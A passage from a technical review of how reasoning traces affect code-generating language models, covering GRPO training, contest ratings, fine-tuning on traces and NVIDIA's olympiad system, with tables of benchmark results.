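Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, tried to predict from a model's reasoning trace whether its answer was correct. They split each trace into segments and had a language model arrange them in a tree, with each segment attached to the one it continued, contradicted or rephrased. They then trained a simple classifier on features of the trees and the text, such as depth, length, number of branches and variety of vocabulary.

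Their tasks were predicting a program's output (CRUXEval), filling in a missing block of code (SAFIM) and translating between programming languages. They made harder versions by chaining two or three programs together. They trained the classifier on single programs only and report that it was right up to 89% of the time.

That figure needs a baseline, because if a model answers 94% of the tasks correctly, always predicting "correct" is right 94% of the time. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with that of the best constant guess, calculated from the models' overall success rates. The comparison is approximate because the researchers tested the classifier on only a fifth of the tasks.

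| Task | DeepSeek-R1, classifier | DeepSeek-R1, constant guess | QwQ-32B, classifier | QwQ-32B, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, one program | 88 | 94 | 89 | 83 |
| CRUXEval, two programs | 75 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| CRUXEval, three programs | 73 | 79 | 74 | 72 |
| SAFIM, one program | 79 | 69 | 79 | 51 |
| SAFIM, two programs | 83 | 83 | 74 | 87 |
| SAFIM, three programs | 81 | 84 | 71 | 91 |

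The classifier clearly beat the constant guess on single SAFIM programs, and by a smaller margin for QwQ-32B on single CRUXEval programs. Elsewhere it did about as well as the constant guess or worse. The shape of a trace therefore helps predict success, but less than the headline figure suggests.

Longer and more fragmented traces failed more often, and traces with a more varied vocabulary failed less often. As with the unit tests, problem difficulty could explain this pattern, because a hard problem both lengthens the trace and lowers the chance of success, and shortening the trace would not make the problem easier.

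Fang and colleagues also had the models retry answers whose traces looked abnormal, with the features added to the prompt. On single CRUXEval programs, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 answers and QwQ-32B corrected 42 of 65. On chains of three programs, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 10 of 66 and QwQ-32B corrected 28 of 104. The researchers retried only answers they already knew to be wrong, which a user can't do, and they gave no figures for retries without the added features.

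### Changing the trace itself

Only an experiment that alters the reasoning trace can show whether the code depends on it. Switching reasoning on and off, budget forcing and cutting traces all do this, and they give stronger evidence than any correlation between features of the trace and success. But they change only the length of the trace, so they can't show which steps matter.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test that alters a model's written reasoning. The model reads a short Python function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, and has to work out f(3). It first writes the value of each variable line by line, including y = 4. The researchers change this to y = 7 and have the model finish the answer. If the model uses the written steps, it should now answer 14, whereas an answer of 8 means it computed the result some other way.

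The matching experiment for contest code would replace the algorithm in a trace with a slower or incorrect one, then run the resulting program on the full tests. In the closest result so far, Jin and colleagues found that all six models they tested wrote worse code with a small model's outlines than with no outline.

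## Models trained to reason, and their contest results

Most reasoning models learned to produce reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, or through fine-tuning on traces from another model trained that way. These models now win programming contests as parts of larger systems. Because those systems also write many programs and respond to the judge's verdicts, a contest score reflects more than the model's reasoning.

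### How test results teach a model to reason

The simplest case in *DeepSeek-R1* is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. A fixed template told the model to write its reasoning in a marked block and then its answer. Training repeated the following cycle:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
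2. If it is a contest problem, software compiles each program and runs it on tests.
3. A response earns one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for keeping its reasoning inside the marked block.
4. The training algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

In the last step, each response i gets an advantage A_i, calculated from its reward r_i and the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards:

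A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the coin exercise. Four traces try the amount 6, find 3 + 3, and lead to dynamic programming code that passes. The other 12 lead to greedy code that fails. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would be nearly +4, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no response is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

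The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then changes the weights to increase

J = mean over i of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β × KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of response i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Making a successful response more likely raises J, but only until ρ_i reaches 1 + ε, which keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

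The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, including the reasoning, so when a program passes, training makes every token of its trace more likely, even those that didn't contribute to the success. Across many thousands of attempts, irrelevant text should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its effects roughly cancel. A useful habit, such as trying a small case before trusting a rule, appears more often in successes, so training reinforces it.

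The reward does not depend on the length or content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's responses still grew steadily longer during training, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

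Because the reward depends on the final program, correct code gets the same reward whether the proof before it is sound or false. A brute-force program that passes weak tests also gets full reward, so the quality of the tests limits what the model can learn. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, and when DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its traces easier to read, performance fell slightly.

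### OpenAI's models on Codeforces

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracks models' ratings over time under the same conditions. The researchers simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all newer than the models' training data, and ran every program on the full tests with time and memory limits.

| System | Codeforces rating | Main change from the row above |
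|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | An ordinary model |
| o1-preview | 1258 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| o1 | 1673 | Further training |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | More reinforcement learning, mostly on programming |
| o1-ioi, filtered | 2092 | Rejects programs that fail the public tests |
| o1-ioi, full selection | 2214 | Also groups and ranks its candidate programs |
| o3 | 2724 | Much more reinforcement learning, no hand-built selection |

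Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((D−R)/400)). For a problem rated 1600, this probability is about 1% for GPT-4o, 60% for o1 and 99.8% for o3.

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 is too large to come from prompt wording or luck, but it doesn't measure reasoning alone. OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code, so it could test a program before submitting it. Running code also helped o1-ioi. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests added 285 points to its rating, about twice its 134-point lead over o1 without that filtering.

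With o3, running code became part of the reasoning. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. In one example, it tested both programs on random strings of one to four letters. o3 used the slow program only to check the fast one, whereas Llama 3.1 8B submitted its slow program in the problem about two concerts.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which has six problems worth 100 points each and allows 50 submissions per problem. The system generated at least 10,000 programs per problem and chose which to submit by running them on tests and ranking them. It scored 213 points, while choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360, so the model could write programs worth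 a gold medal but the system could not identify them. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions chosen from 1,024 programs.

### Training on the code first and the explanation second

Developers can also train a model on reasoning that someone else wrote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, tested whether the reasoning should come before the code. They fine-tuned models on a synthetic dataset that separates the two, using each order. Training on code first and an explanation second beat the usual order by a relative 9.86%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55%.

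A model writes from left to right, so an explanation placed after the code can't change that code. Such explanations must have helped during training, perhaps because learning to predict them improved the weights that the model also uses to write programs. This benefit seems to contradict the success of reinforcement learning, where the reasoning comes first, and the early experiment on LaMDA, in which reasoning written after the answer did not help. But the LaMDA experiment changed only the prompt, so it could not have produced a benefit that comes from training.

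Training on reasoning first also carries a risk, because fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reasoning in its examples whether or not it could have reached that reasoning itself. On a new problem it has to write its own chain, which may be wrong. Explanations of known solutions also tend to leave out false starts, so they give little practice in noticing mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens chains that the model wrote itself and that led to a passing program. The fine-tuning experiment by Zheng, Decugis and colleagues is consistent with this concern about fine-tuning, since deleting the reasoning from their training dialogues lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

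A later experiment by NVIDIA shows that reasoning-first fine-tuning can still work very well. NVIDIA used more than a million long traces from a strong reasoning model. A model may learn from such traces how to search for a solution, but learn from shorter explanations only how to describe one. The result from Liu, Li and colleagues is therefore evidence about one kind of training data, and it doesn't show that models code better without thinking first.

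### Pausing inside the program

Some difficulties appear only while the model is writing the program. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop at any token, write a short block of reasoning and then continue the program. The software deletes these blocks before running the code. In the coin exercise, for example, a model could pause at the return statement to consider what to return when no combination of coins makes the amount.

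The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on about 5,000 examples of this format, which they got from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used GRPO on 14,000 programming problems, with eight attempts at each. Correct code accounted for 90% of the reward and the format for 10%. The table compares the method with prompts and with ordinary GRPO, in which the model reasons only before the code. The scores are pass@1 in percent:

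| Method | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6 | 34.3 | 88.4 | 70.7 | 61.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 53.9 | 30.9 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 |
| Self-Planning prompt | 49.2 | 31.1 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| Prompt to pause inside the code | 41.1 | 34.4 | 84.8 | 67.4 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuning on pauses only | 47.9 | 32.3 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 60.6 |
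| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3 | 36.0 | 88.6 | 81.7 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuning on pauses, then GRPO | 69.4 | 37.2 | 91.5 | 82.9 | 70.3 |

Asking the model to pause lowered its average score by 4.1 points, and fine-tuning it on examples of pausing did not help. Reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO raised the score by 7.4 points, and adding the pauses raised it by another 1.9. On LiveCodeBench, the step-by-step and Self-Planning prompts each lowered the score by about three points, while ordinary GRPO raised it by only 1.7. The researchers limited each training attempt to 4,096 tokens, too few for the model to learn the long searches that contest problems can require.

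Two models that other teams fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 54.8% and 58.0% on the same four benchmarks, below the original model's 61.0%. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning therefore doesn't always help.

To test whether the content of the pauses matters, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with meaningless padding. The LeetCode score fell from 69.4% to 67.6%, almost the same as ordinary GRPO's. They suggest that choosing where to pause is useful in itself, but the scores seem to show that nearly all of the small advantage over ordinary GRPO came from what the model wrote in the pauses. The format reward also required at least one pause in every program, even the simplest, so the pauses weren't entirely on demand. The method used fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO because the model wrote less before it started on the code.

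Reasoning can also make an easy problem harder. SEER, a method that Shuzheng Gao and three colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, addresses this weakness. It trains one model to propose reasoning steps and another to judge them, and it can skip the reasoning and write the code directly. With DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, SEER improved LiveCodeBench scores by 3.5 to 5.3 points and HumanEval scores by 1.9 to 9.1 points.

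### Problems rated above 3000

The gains on LiveCodeBench come from problems that are modest by contest standards. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, collected 584 harder problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and captured them as the contests took place. They called a problem easy if its rating was at most 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. Each model had one attempt without tools, and the table gives a selection of the results:

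| Model | Reasoning | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | Yes | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 557 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 16.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 804 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1006 |
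| GPT-4o | No | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The ratings are not comparable with OpenAI's, since GPT-4o has 592 here and 808 there.

The percentages fit sets of 71 easy and 71 medium problems. If so, Claude solved 12 easy problems without its reasoning trace and 26 with it, but only one medium problem either way. R1, which DeepSeek built from the V3 base model, solved 40 easy problems, while V3 solved nine. Reasoning models did not always score higher, however. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, slightly outscored Claude even when Claude's reasoning was on.

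Reasoning helped most with combinatorics and with problems that depend on knowing standard techniques. It helped less with problems that require one insight and little code. An easy example is the two-concert problem, where the answer depends only on whether the total is even. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model failed mostly because its ideas were wrong, and writing the code was a relative strength.

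The zeros in the hard column are the scores of models from early 2025. A year later, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reported single-attempt scores of up to 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, with the open model GLM-5.2 scoring highest. That figure combines all difficulty levels, so it does not show how many hard problems the model solved. Live contests give clearer evidence that AI systems can now solve hard problems.

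### Wins in live contests

An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where teams of three students have five hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved 11 of them. An experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last and hardest problem, which no human team solved.

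The AtCoder World Tour Finals brings 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another. It had usually finished earlier AtCoder contests within an hour.

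The two problems that no finalist solved fit LiveCodeBench Pro's description of hard problems, which are ones that the strongest contestants sometimes fail to solve during a contest. But they have no Codeforces ratings, and the system had far more computation than a single attempt uses. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that scales up computing power during the contest. It had no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the result was so lopsided that *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) called the contest probably the last realistic chance for humans to win.

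OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where contestants compete for the best score on an open-ended optimization task, after its model came second there a year earlier. Meanwhile, the Japanese company Sakana AI had used an agent that combined several frontier models to win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

None of these wins shows how much the reasoning contributed. A winning system may combine a better-trained model, thousands of attempts, a good way of choosing among them, and feedback from the judge, and the accounts of the contests do not separate their effects.

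### How one small model went from 130 points to 468

Ficek and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, published scores for each stage of their system. They began with Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They fine-tuned it on 1.2 million reasoning traces that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written for a collection of 22,000 problems. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. They removed the IOI 2025, ICPC 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the training data.

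| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench Pro, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 of 600 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |

These scores are averages for a single program per problem. Fine-tuning accounts for 150 of the 161 points gained on the IOI problems, and reinforcement learning for the other 11.

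The small contribution from reinforcement learning has several possible causes. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and earned a single reward at the end, which gives the algorithm little information about which steps were useful. The training was also brief. The team chose the model from step 39, after about 40,000 attempts, while R1-Zero trained on more than 5 million (10,400 steps of 512 attempts). The traces may also have already provided much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, since a reasoning model wrote them. Without those traces, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the original model's score only from 130 points to about 149.

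For contests, the team added GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge returns a score for each part of the problem. In the next round, the model receives the best scores so far and three of its earlier programs. The average IOI 2025 score rose from 360.6 after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

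The last 107.6 points may not all come from feedback, because the later rounds also added up to 800 more programs and 40 more submissions per problem. In a separate test, the trained model wrote 200 independent programs per problem and kept its best result on each part, averaging 461 points without feedback. That method counts 200 submissions, four times the contest limit, so GenCorrect's advantage is that it does slightly better with 50. Generating 1,000 independent programs and choosing 50 without feedback would show how much the revision itself adds.

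The number of attempts made a similar difference to another small NVIDIA model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the same olympiad, less than one point above the gold threshold, from at most 2,000 programs per subtask (a separately scored part of a problem). With the same weights and up to 5,000 programs per subtask, the model could reach 507.66.

### The system that outscored every contestant at IOI 2026

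For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues used the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on reasoning traces but skipped reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much at that size. They generated the traces with GLM-5.2 this time because a version trained on them scored 59.4% of the IOI 2025 points in single attempts, compared with 50.7% for one trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's traces.

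The team then gave up some accuracy for speed. Storing the model's weights in a four-bit format cut the single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8%, but the model wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per second. They judged that more attempts would help more than better ones. In the final round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. To choose the last ten submissions, the software ran the programs on 100 test inputs that the model had helped create.

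The system competed while the contest was under way, before the problems were public, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Global Times reported in *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The olympiad did not supervise the run, and the score is not part of the official rankings.

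In five later runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure, the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72. A typical run would also have beaten Xu, but the weakest scored about three points less than Xu did.

The team had the same time limit as the human contestants but used up to 760 GPUs. If each program took about 84,000 tokens, as the model's earlier answers to IOI 2025 problems did, 1,800 attempts would total roughly 150 million tokens per problem, more than a person could read in ten hours.

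The stage-by-stage scores separate the effect of training from that of repeated attempts better than any other contest result, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. This is because fine-tuning taught the models new solutions as well as a way of reasoning. Running the same system with its reasoning switched off would measure what the trace adds. NVIDIA plans to release the competition model and its inference code, which would let other researchers run that test.
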